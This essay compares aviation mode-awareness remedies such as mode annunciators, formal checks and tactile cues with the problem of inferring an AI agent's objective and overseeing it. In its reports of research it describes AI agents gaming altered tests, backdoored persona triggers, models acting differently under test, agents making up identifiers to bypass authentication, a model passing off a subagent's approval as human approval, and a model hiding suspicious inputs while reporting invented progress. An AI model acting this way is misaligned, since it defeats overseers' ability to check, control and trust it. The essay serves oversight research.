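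Context affects deployed models in less artificial ways. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents for misaligned behaviour. Scores were near zero when a scenario contained neither a threat nor an opportunity, and no two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. The paper concludes that agentic misalignment "does not occur spontaneously", but a finite set of scenarios cannot establish that.

Describing a system by its objective is useful only when the description is shorter than a list of what the system does and lets someone predict what it will do in the next case. Any behaviour can be described as a single objective if the description may be as long as the behaviour. So the fact that a model of this kind can be given a single objective with conditions attached, such as "be helpful, except when the prompt resembles certain training data", does not show that the description is useful.

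### A coding agent and 200 tasks

Suppose a developer has trained a coding agent and thinks there is a 90% chance that its behaviour is directed at writing correct code and a 10% chance that it is directed at passing the tests that come with each task. The developer watches the agent complete 200 tasks. In each one the tests are accurate, so code passes if and only if it is correct.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of this evidence. One multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of how probable each hypothesis makes the result. If both hypotheses give a successful result the same probability *q* on every task, then

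odds after 200 tasks = (90/10) × (*q*/*q*)²⁰⁰ = 90/10.

The developer has learned nothing about which objective the agent has. The 200 successes are evidence that the agent will succeed on a similar task tomorrow, which is easy to mistake for evidence about its objective.

A task with a wrong test would distinguish the two. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built many such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests in existing collections of programming problems. One task is to count the whole numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers instructed the agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had taken a shortcut.

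One well-chosen task of this kind changes the odds more than any number of ordinary ones. Suppose an agent directed at correct code would pass an altered test 2% of the time, by accident, and an agent directed at passing tests would pass it 80% of the time. If the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of correct code, a single pass changes them to 9 × 0.02/0.80 = 0.225 to 1, so the probability that the agent is directed at correct code falls from 90% to about 18%. A single failure raises that probability to about 98%.

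The developer asked which of two objectives the agent had. For GPT-5, a real agent, the answer seems to depend on the type of task and the wording of the prompt. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set based on bugs in real software projects, but only 2.9% of those in a set of short, self-contained problems. Prompt wording mattered just as much. In a version where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts, one of which did not ask it to pass the tests. It passed 1% of the time under a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

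Even a high score on altered tests doesn't show why a system takes shortcuts. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three kinds of system that would all exploit tests in training. A system might seek reward itself, or something close to it. It might seek a high score as a way to gain influence after training, which it wants for the sake of some long-term goal. Or it might have a patchwork of habits that happened to score well, such as writing the expected answers into the code. The post argues that the difference matters most after training. A patchwork of habits is unlikely to produce a competent plan in an unprecedented situation, but a system with a long-term goal might disable its oversight.

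### Why more observation may not help

In principle, the ambiguity in the coding example could easily be resolved by finding a task on which the hypotheses predict different behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that another kind of ambiguity would remain even if an observer knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation.

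Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives a value to each action in each state. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy *π*, a rule for choosing actions, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only *π* and has to work backwards to *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

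Such a planner sounds like a cheat, and a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. The absurd explanations turned out to be among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always follows *π* | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever *π* does, 0 for anything else |
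| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever *π* does, 0 for anything else |

Describing each pair takes little more than describing *π* itself, which every explanation of *π* must do anyway. Simplicity also fails to distinguish an objective from its opposite. An agent that pursues *R* competently behaves exactly like one that pursues −*R* and gets every choice backwards, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

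The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, because program length depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann, who were studying human preferences, conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and support this by pointing to the complexity of human biases. Their proof that any reward function can fit a policy also covers the policies of AI systems, but their case for the conjecture applies less well to these systems, which might be irrational in simpler ways.

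They resolve this by adding assumptions that observation cannot supply. Interpreting the coding agent's behavior also requires such an assumption. If the agent passes an altered test, its objective may be to pass tests, or it may be to write correct code, with the agent being bad at noticing when a test contradicts the task. A developer who has seen it solve the unaltered version will probably make the sensible assumption that it was competent enough to understand the task, which makes the first explanation much more likely.

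An AI system's beliefs can be unknown even when its objective is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that is known to choose the treatment it expects to give the best results. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works in ordinary patients, and we want to predict what it will choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has brought to a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of causal beliefs that match all the data on ordinary patients but disagree about the new ones. The figures below count recoveries as good results.

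| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, under either set of beliefs | 2 in 5 recover | 3 in 5 recover | B |
| With the second drug, under one set | 1 in 5 recover | 4 in 5 recover | B |
| With the second drug, under the other set | 4 in 5 recover | 2 in 5 recover | A |

Predicting what a system will do requires knowing its beliefs as well as its objective, and with language models observers usually know neither. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. People can guess an animal's drives well enough to infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's drives are in dispute. A chat model also takes few actions that can be compared with its statements, so when it outputs two contradictory statements, it is unclear which one to count as its belief.

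### Five conditions for a remedy

The cockpit remedies depend on facts about autopilots that nobody had much reason to state. Five of these facts matter for AI systems, though not every remedy depends on all five.

1. *Someone can list the system's states.* Rushby's repaired autopilot had seven, and a program could visit each one. A display cannot label a state that is missing from the list, and an instructor cannot teach it. Dubiński and colleagues found states that nobody would have listed. They trained models to take on Hitler's persona, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" attached, so that the behaviour would not appear without that instruction. For some of the models, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back.

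2. *A signal is tied to the system's real state.* The FMA is useful because its label normally changes when the mode changes. A language model's self-report, including its written reasoning, has no such guaranteed connection to what drives its actions. In the AM-Bench results, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of cases under the conditions most favourable to misbehaviour, but only 30% of its responses contained full strategic reasoning. Outside measurement, such as a log kept by equipment that the system does not control, is tied to its actions. It is not tied to its objective.

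3. *There is a fixed reference for correct behaviour.* ImpossibleBench has one, because the written task settles what counts as a shortcut. OpenAI had no rule for the right number of goblins. Its staff had to judge which creature words were a tic, and decided that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

4. *The system behaves the same when someone is watching.* Santos-Grueiro writes a policy as *π*(*a* | *h*, *z*), the probability of action *a* given the history *h* and a further signal *z*. If *z* carries any information about whether a test is under way, a system can comply in every test and do something else afterwards. Under stated assumptions, no finite set of behavioural tests can then pick out the system's real alignment from the alternatives that would pass the same tests. The proof does not require a motive. A system that has merely overfitted to the style of test questions causes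 the same problem.

5. *Someone has the time and the power to act.* The crew at Bangalore lacked the time, and the captain at Nagoya lacked the knowledge. For an AI agent, the condition is that a person can stop or reverse an action before the harm is done, and knows how.

### The argument against transfer

A general argument holds that none of the remedies can work without a specification. Laid out in steps, it runs:

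1. Each remedy brings something, such as a label, a display or a pilot's beliefs, into line with a correct account of the system.
2. For an autopilot, the specification provides that account.
3. For a trained AI system, developers have a specification of what they want and none of what they got.
4. Records of behaviour cannot fill the gap, because they fit more than one objective.
5. The system's self-reports cannot fill it either, because nothing guarantees that they are true.
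6. The remedies therefore fail when the objective is unknown.

The first step of the argument treats an account of a system's rules and an account of what the system is doing as the same thing. Formal comparison requires the rules, but a crew can read an altimeter without knowing them. The crew that climbed to 28,500 feet when cleared to 24,000 could have caught the error from their altitude alone, without understanding the capture mode. Similarly, a display of an AI agent's actions might be useful to someone who doesn't know its objective.

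Developers have no account of what training produced in a model's weights, but they can explain parts of the product built around them. Anthropic knew when Claude Fable 5 would weaken an answer because it had designed that intervention. The software around a model, which controls details such as which files an agent can open, also has written rules.

The proofs show that records of behaviour do not single out one objective or one set of beliefs, but such records can still rule out some choices. Bellot and colleagues work out when they do. In their medical example, 2 in 5 ordinary patients already had the relevant blood pressure and recovered on treatment B. The other 3 in 5 did not have that blood pressure, so the data do not show how they would respond with it. The AI's expected recovery rate for B could therefore be anything from 2/5 to 5/5, and the same reasoning puts A between 1/5 and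 4/5. These ranges overlap, so neither treatment can be excluded. If instead 9 in 10 patients had that blood pressure, and 7 of those 9 recovered on B and 3 of them on A, then B would lie between 7/10 and 8/10 and A between 3/10 and 4/10, so a competent system with this objective would not choose A. Prediction improves as the new situation becomes more like the old ones. The calculation assumes that the objective is known and that the system behaves the same way when observed.

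The step about self-reports leaves out other sources of evidence. Santos-Grueiro argues that distinguishing systems that pass the same tests would require information beyond their inputs and outputs. Developers can get such information by inspecting training data and rewards, as OpenAI did, and researchers can get it by training probes, small classifiers that read a property of a model from its internal activations. How far to trust this evidence is an empirical question.

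A remedy fails if it requires knowing the system's objective or a complete set of rules, because nobody has either. This rules out formal comparison in its original form and any course meant to teach operators the system's actual objective, but not every display or every limit on what a system can do.

### Were aviation's specifications any better?

One objection to this argument is that aviation never had complete specifications. Pilots' manuals left out some of what the autopilots did, and even the international standard for adaptive cruise control in cars was ambiguous. If the remedies helped anyway, the lack of a complete specification doesn't make them useless.

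People usually reply that someone could still look up what the system will do. Airbus knew what pushing hard on the control column would do in go-around mode, even if the pilots at Nagoya did not. If the documents don't cover it, someone could read the code, as with the robotic wheelchair.

An AI system also has a complete record, because its weights and the software that runs them determine its response to any input as fully as the wheelchair's code did. But people wrote the wheelchair's code as rules that other people can read, and nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way. A developer can run the model on a particular input and see what happens, but has to think of the input first.

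The training records are closer to something one could look up. OpenAI eventually traced the goblin habit to its rewards and data, so an unintended tendency can sometimes be explained. But its staff had to notice the habit before they knew what to search for, and they found a statistical association rather than a rule. The search later turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too. By contrast, an Airbus engineer could have answered a question about go-around mode before any pilot encountered the problem.

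Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who does not know the misaligned training data is unlikely to guess which cues will trigger the behaviour. If so, the company that trained a model has an advantage over customers who cannot see that data, roughly like a manufacturer's advantage over a flight crew. Even the company would have had trouble identifying the cue for the models that adopted a persona when told not to, since a search of the training data for that instruction would have found only its opposite.

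## Formal comparison when the specification has to be inferred from behaviour

Rushby's check compared two written state machines, one describing the pilot's expectations and the other describing the autopilot. An analyst can also write down what an operator expects of an AI agent, but has no written account of the agent to compare it with. The analyst could instead use a state machine inferred from records of what the agent did, the documents that describe how it should behave, or the rules of the ordinary software through which it acts.

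### Inferring a state machine from an agent's records

An agent's trace lists the messages it received and sent and the tools it used. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turns traces from twelve public datasets into finite state machines. The agents had worked on tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service.

The method first replaces each message with a short label, usually the name of a tool, and discards the rest. A coding run might become *user, search, edit, search, execute*. It then arranges all the runs in a tree that branches wherever two runs diverge, and merges all the points that follow the same label. The two searches in the example become one state, so the resulting state machine contains a loop between searching and editing. Finally, the method deletes any transition that occurred only once across all runs, unless it is the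 only way out of its state.

The resulting machines have between 7 and 43 states, always one more than the number of labels. They could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in runs that Cho and colleagues had held back for testing. A machine that allowed everything would also score well, so on some datasets the researchers tested random sequences and real runs with the steps shuffled. The machines rejected all of the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs.

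However, a state in these machines records only the agent's last action, and a mode often depends on more than that. Suppose an analyst applied the method to many recorded climbs in the MD-88. With the capture armed, the recorded sequence might be *arm capture, select vertical speed, level off*. Without it, the sequence would be *select vertical speed, fly through*. The method merges the two points after *select vertical speed* into one state, from which the aircraft may either level off or fly through. The resulting machine can reproduce every recorded climb, but it omits whether the capture is armed, which is what the pilot needs to know.

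An older algorithm, Alergia, would keep the two situations apart, given enough climbs, because it merges states only if what follows them is statistically similar. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) used it in *ATLAS* to study an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable Linux computers. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 computers. The raw commands varied too much to compare directly, so a language model sorted the commands and their results into categories, merged categories with the same meaning and labelled each step. Alergia then used these labels to build a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition.

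On one of the computers, a configuration mistake lets an ordinary user run any command as the administrator. The chain shows that after discovering the mistake, the agent took control immediately in 30% of cases and explored further in the rest. A single run could not have shown this split. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they do not know exactly why the agent takes a redundant step when it already has the information it needs.

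The extra states can make predictions worse. When Cho and colleagues used both kinds of machine to predict which runs would fail, their simpler machines did better than Alergia's on eight of nine datasets, because each state had more observations. So the machine that best predicts failure may be too coarse to show the modes.

### One machine for four models

Three of the datasets come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all done the same tasks. Cho and colleagues built one machine for each set of tasks from all four models' runs, and each machine could follow every model perfectly. They took this as evidence that the structure of an agent's behaviour depends more on its tools, tasks and prompts than on the model.

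The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because a machine built from all the models' runs already contains each model's common transitions. A more informative test used a machine built from one model's runs to replay another's. On average, the machine could follow 96.2% of the steps in the airline tasks, 97.2% in the shop tasks and 99.0% in the telecom tasks. The models therefore took mostly the same steps in the same order, and differed mainly in how often they took them.

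Such a machine seems unlikely to reveal an agent's objective, because an agent has to find a reservation before it can cancel it, whatever its goal. On τ²-bench, even the successful and failed runs produced machines with the same structure. If the structure doesn't distinguish success from failure, it probably doesn't distinguish an agent directed at helping customers from one directed at satisfying an automatic grader. As with the 200 ordinary coding tasks, the structure is about equally probable under either objective. The four models may share an objective, but the machine could look the same if they did not.

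The work on penetration testing supports the same conclusion. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used their Markov chains to suggest one step at a time to a much smaller model, Ministral 14B, its successes rose from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60. The chains evidently contain useful knowledge about how to break into these computers, and a model with different training can use it, as one would expect if the chains describe the task.

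The frequencies may contain more information about the model. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers to predict failure from details such as how often a run visited each state and how many errors occurred there. The chance that a classifier rated a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one averaged 0.877 when the training and test runs came from the same model, and 0.786 when they came from different models. Some of the signs of failure are therefore specific to a model. A difference in objectives might also show up in the frequencies, but training a classifier to find it would require runs labelled with the agent's true objective, and nobody has those labels for a deployed model.

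The labels also discard details that could distinguish objectives. For one coding dataset, Cho and colleagues grouped 175 commands into a few categories such as search, edit, execute and submit. An agent that repairs faulty code and an agent that rewrites the test could both produce the trace *search, edit, execute, submit*. An analyst could use separate labels for editing code and editing tests, but would first have to suspect that the difference mattered.

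### Behaviour that the records do not contain

Rushby's simplified aircraft allowed more behaviour than a real one, so a check that found no problems in it also held for the real aircraft. An inferred machine may leave out things the agent can do, so the same check may miss problems. Records contain only what the agent did, and a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold implies that such examples cannot in general identify the machine that produced them. Cho and colleagues therefore claim to recover only a summary of the observed runs, not the process that generated them.

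An inferred machine is therefore more useful for refuting an operator's beliefs than for confirming them. Suppose the operator of a coding agent believes the agent always runs the tests after its last edit. If the machine has a transition from *edit* straight to *submit*, the belief is wrong, because every transition comes from a real run. If the transition is missing, the belief may still be wrong, because the agent may not have skipped the tests yet.

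The number of runs needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a behaviour appears in 1 run in 10,000 and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is 0.9999ⁿ. This is about 90% for 1,000 runs and falls to 5% at about 30,000. Cho and colleagues' method usually needs more runs, because it deletes a transition that occurs only once. The table assumes that the behaviour adds one new transition each time it appears.

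| Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once | Chance of seeing it at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 80% |
| 48,000 | 99% | 95% |

A company whose agent does 100,000 tasks a day would see this behaviour about ten times daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

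Developers can sometimes forecast a rare behaviour before they observe it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a particular harmful output. The highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, and they used this trend to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. However, an analyst has to choose the behaviour first, and test queries may not resemble real ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for one rare behaviour, severe overuse of resources, in twelve models, and these varied substantially with the kind of prompts used. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that a change in the inputs after deployment can make catastrophic failures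 much more common.

If a behaviour never appears under test, because the tests lack its trigger or because the model detects that it is being tested, no number of runs will reveal it. Its probability in each test run is zero, so the chance of missing it is 1 for any *n*. After 1,000 clean runs, a developer can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000 under the test conditions, but the runs give no such limit for other conditions.

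### Comparing an agent with its written instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public descriptions of the objective each company intends for its models. Comparing a model with one of them, like checking an aircraft against its intended design, can show that the model departs from what its developer wanted, but not what objective it has instead.

*SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated audit of this kind, which turns each statement in a company's document into test prompts and uses language models to judge the answers. The highest average score against a developer's own document was 84%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *SpecEval* also cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI's specification opposed sycophancy, so anyone who had relied on it to predict the model's behaviour would have been wrong about this.

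These documents are also much less precise than an autopilot's specification. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out that principles in ordinary language can conflict and that nobody can prove a model complies with one. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to look for such conflicts.

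Translating the principles into formal rules could introduce new errors. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues discuss, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. These rates may not carry over to behaviour documents, but a wrong translation could still make a checker miss violations in an unsafe plan.

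A developer's instructions to a particular agent are more concrete. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that checks traces against these instructions. A language model extracts only the rules stated explicitly in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and in the tool schema, which lists the agent's tools and the inputs each one accepts. Some rules govern what the agent writes, such as a ban on subjective comments. Others govern the order of its actions, forbid one tool call from following another or restrict a tool's inputs. AgentPex also uses the customer's request to derive the steps the agent should take and the result they should produce. Language models then score the trace against each set of rules and expectations.

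In one airline task, a customer with seven reservations wanted to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and τ²-bench gave it a full score because the database ended in the correct state. AgentPex found that the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. The agent had also failed to check that the cancellations had gone through, a step in AgentPex's predicted plan.

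Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces from three models. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with full marks, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Most of these violations look minor. In 449 of the 723 recorded instances, the model wrote to the customer while calling a tool. More worryingly, o4-mini changed customers' accounts seven times without verifying who they were, which neither of the other models did.

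The state machines in the previous study would not have shown either kind of violation. A message containing a tool call is labelled only with the tool's name, so any accompanying text is lost. A state that records only the last step cannot show whether the agent verified the customer's identity several steps earlier. The models could therefore differ greatly in how well they follow rules, despite the similar structure that Cho and colleagues found across them.

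A broken rule is evidence of what the agent did, but it doesn't establish that the agent was "willful", the word used in the paper's title. In eleven cases Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up prices in its reply instead of using the required calculator. The model might have lost track of the instruction, or training might have favoured shorter runs. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent may implicitly treat the calculator as unnecessary, and ask whether skipping it is a fault when the sum is right. They want developers to distinguish rules that an agent must follow from advice.

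Following every rule doesn't establish an agent's objective either, because an agent whose objective is to pass audits would also follow the rules that auditors check. AgentPex also has no rule to apply to behaviour that the developer's instructions don't cover. For example, if a coding agent's instructions never mention the tests, editing a test breaks no rule.

The tool's accuracy is also uncertain. Reviewers found no false alarms among 13 of the violations it flagged, but that sample is very small. When Sharma and colleagues used the scores for rules about the agent's output to predict which tasks had failed, one reasonable threshold caught only 48% of the failures. They tested AgentPex on a single benchmark. They also scored each trace only once, so they don't know how much the scores would change if they repeated the evaluation.

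### Checking the software around the model

An AI agent acts through ordinary software, which controls the files it can open, the commands it can run and the approvals it needs. People wrote this software, so an analyst can check it much as Rushby checked the autopilot. The analyst still lacks the model's own rules, but can instead assume that the model might take any available action at any time. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentVerify, a system that treats a language model this way inside a formal state machine. If the check finds no problems, that result also applies to the real system, as it did with Rushby's simplified aircraft.

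Suppose a coding agent can edit files, run system commands and submit its work, after which the software runs the tests. The developer wants it to run the original tests, so the editing tool blocks changes to the test folder. A model checker needs only two variables, which record whether the tests are original and whether the agent has submitted. The checker tries every sequence of actions and finds a violation after two steps, when the agent overwrites a test with a system command and then submits. If the developer makes the folder read-only for system commands too, the checker finds no violation.

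This result holds whether the agent aims to write correct code or to pass tests, because the check assumes nothing about how the agent chooses its actions. The check does assume that the read-only setting works as described. An agent that aims to pass tests could still write the expected answers into its code, because all the edits it would need are permitted. The developer has ruled out one way of cheating but still doesn't know whether the agent would have used it.

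Checks of this kind already find faults in real designs. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which extracts a graph of an agent's workflow from any of four common programming frameworks and checks it before the agent runs. In a study of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy on human approval. AgentProof checked graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. But it requires a finite workflow defined in advance, and most deployed agents decide their next steps as they go. An analyst can still check those agents' permissions and tool interfaces, which stay the same whatever plan the agent makes.

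The rules also have to cover the outcome people care about. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, safeguards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions in simulated customer service, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and others found different unsafe routes after a safeguard blocked the first. These figures need replication. An analyst who models authentication as a step that always works would miss the made-up identifiers, because the fault lies in what the software accepts as proof of identity.

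## Announcing the current mode

An announcement of the automation's mode helps an operator only if it is true and the operator notices and understands it. In cockpits, truth has been the easiest of these to achieve. The autopilot stores its current mode in a variable, like *p* in Rushby's model, which determines the rule it follows. The flight mode annunciator (FMA) reads the same variable and displays the mode's name. The label can still be wrong if the display fails or if its designers used one label for several variables, as with GO AROUND on the A300. But for a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens had to create false labels in a simulator to see how pilots reacted to them.

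A trained AI model has no variable that stores its objective, so its objective is much harder to label accurately than a cockpit mode. The aviation evidence on whether people notice and understand mode labels still matters, because the operators are people.

### Looking at a label without understanding it

According to Rosenkrans, Boeing researchers estimated in 2004 that pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes, even though the display draws a green box around the new label. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which the vertical mode changed without a pilot command. The display showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

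The same thing happens on ordinary flights. In December 2007, the captain of a Boeing 737 reported that his aircraft had met another aircraft's wake while turning to an assigned heading. The roll mode changed from the one that holds a selected heading to one that follows the pilot's control wheel. Neither pilot noticed that the aircraft had turned past its heading until a controller corrected them, and the deviation reached about 70 degrees.

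Pilots miss some mode changes because they are looking elsewhere. In 2006, Björklund and colleagues used eye tracking to study mode awareness and found that crews relied little on the flight mode annunciator (FMA) and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways.

The 2007 study showed that looking at the label is often not enough. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario while the researchers recorded where they looked. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes how the researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during cruise, a vertical navigation mode in which it would not start its planned descent. To descend on schedule, the pilots needed a related mode, VNAV PTH. Four of the twenty made sure they were in it in time. Of the other sixteen, nine looked directly at the VNAV ALT label and did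 nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven pilots who apparently never looked at it, but the other nine had already looked at it. Mumaw and Billman suggest that these nine either did not take in which VNAV mode was active or did not know how it would affect the aircraft. Eye tracking cannot distinguish these explanations or establish that a pilot was paying attention, since a pilot can look at a display while thinking about something else. Pilots also tend to strongly expect a particular value when they look at an indication, which makes reading faster but may make a wrong value easier to miss.

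For these reasons, Mumaw and Billman think the best evidence of awareness may be whether the pilot takes the right action. Airlines would need such evidence to know whether their advice about monitoring works. In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, Sarter (2024) found that the existing guidance is broad and mostly describes the desired result without explaining how pilots should achieve it.

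### Cues for touch and peripheral vision

Pilots read the FMA with central vision, which they also need for most of their other instruments. Two experiments tested whether cues to another sense could attract their attention instead. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes the first, which Aaron Sklar and Sarter published in 1999. They divided 21 flight instructors into three groups of seven. One group had only the usual visual cues for unexpected mode changes, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and the third had both.

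The group with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the vibrating device also responded faster, in about two seconds instead of five for one event and about a second sooner for most others.

Mark Nikolic and Sarter tested cues for peripheral vision in the second experiment. Some pilots had a more conspicuous FMA, and others had a strip along the bottom of both monitors that changed when the mode did. Sarter compares the results in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*. Peripheral cues improved detection without making pilots worse at their other tasks, but pilots still missed a considerable number of changes. A later study found that such cues were harder to detect against moving background objects of a similar colour, which are common on modern flight displays. Touch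 had the greatest advantage when pilots were busiest.

The cues could also indicate which of two kinds of mode change had occurred. The peripheral experiment used a different colour for each kind, and pilots misidentified 1 of 576 changes. The touch experiment used vibration on the inner or outer wrist, and pilots misidentified 7 of 168.

These were small experiments on desktop simulators. Pilots sometimes missed the vibration when they were using that arm on the controls, and vibration from the aircraft might mask it. The cue also distinguished only two changes, while a typical airliner has roughly 25 modes. A vibration can prompt a pilot to look at the FMA, but it would not have helped the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did not change it.

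### Four requirements for a mode announcement

In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend that a display show the system's current mode, the goals of that mode, how the system works in it and the conditions under which it will change to another. The VNAV ALT label met only the first requirement. The recommendation is one of fourteen design rules that they drew from 120 articles and revised after trials with 21 practitioners. They acknowledge that the rules still need empirical testing, but this one covers the information that pilots lacked in the studies.

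A coding agent might have three permission settings: read files only, change files after asking, or change files without asking. The table compares the agent's permission setting with the trained model inside it.

| Requirement | Permission setting | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | The software stores it | No known variable contains it |
| Goals of the mode | The developer can state them | The developer can state the intended objective, but not the true one |
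| How the system works in it | Written rules determine which actions need approval | Nobody can read the rules from the weights |
| When it will change | When the user changes the setting, or when a written condition applies | Unforeseen details of a prompt can change the behaviour |

The last row is a particular problem for a display, because a designer who doesn't know about a trigger, such as the fishing trip in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, can't warn users about it.

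Another of the fourteen rules requires a display to reveal when a system is "misaligned to the world", even if the system cannot detect this. Jalaeian and colleagues mean a system with a wrong picture of its surroundings, such as a self-driving car with mud on its sensors. The remedy is to show the system's interpretation alongside independent information about the world. An AI system with an unintended objective may still have an accurate picture of the world, and there is no independent reading of its objective to show alongside the intended one.

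### Settings that the software controls

A permission indicator can be as trustworthy as a flight mode annunciator (FMA) if it reads the same variable that the software checks before it carries out an action. Suppose the screen shows "approval required". If the software blocks file changes until the user approves them, the label is true whatever the model is trying to do. If the developer has only written "ask before changing files" in the model's instructions, the label may be wrong because the model may not follow them, just as o4-mini sometimes skipped the required identity check in Sharma and colleagues' study.

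The approval also has to reach the software by a route that the model cannot use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a subagent, a second AI agent working under it, approve an action, and then used that approval as if a human had given it. An indicator that showed "approved by a human" whenever such a message arrived would have been wrong. A button that only the user can press would avoid the problem.

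An indicator of this kind still has the problems familiar from aviation. A user supervising several agents could easily overlook a small label that changes from "ask first" to "act without asking", so a sound or vibration might help. The user also needs to know which actions the setting covers. "Ask before changing files" might not apply to a system command that changes a file, an exception like the A300's in go-around mode. Designers can test whether users understand such exceptions, because the software determines the correct answers.

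The indicator gives no information about how the agent will use the permissions it has, or to what end.

### The model's statements about itself

An operator could ask the model what it is trying to do. Some of a model's answers about itself depend on its internal state. In an experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, they found an active internal pattern associated with the word "soccer". When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby instead. In another experiment, they added the pattern for "lightning" and asked whether Claude noticed an inserted thought. Claude identified lightning.

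A model's answer can leave out what its internal state contains. Gurnee and colleagues examined an audit in which a testing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, according to which Anthropic had disbanded the team that studies its models' internals. The model did not mention the results in its reply and instead reported invented research progress. Patterns associated with "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were active while the model processed the results. An operator who read only the reply would not have learned that the model had received suspicious material or that it had internally marked it as fake.

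In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, explained why training a model to give honest reports might fail, and called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge". In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks normal, but the system's internal state may represent the theft. The developer therefore trains a reporter, an additional component that reads the internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the answers used in training.

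Two reporters could do equally well at this. One translates the system's internal state into an answer. The other predicts what a person looking at the evidence would believe and gives that as the answer. The two agree whenever people are right, so training data from those cases cannot distinguish them. The coding agent's 200 ordinary tasks presented the same difficulty. The reporters disagree when the evidence misleads people, but the training answers are then wrong too, so including those cases would favour the reporter that predicts human beliefs.

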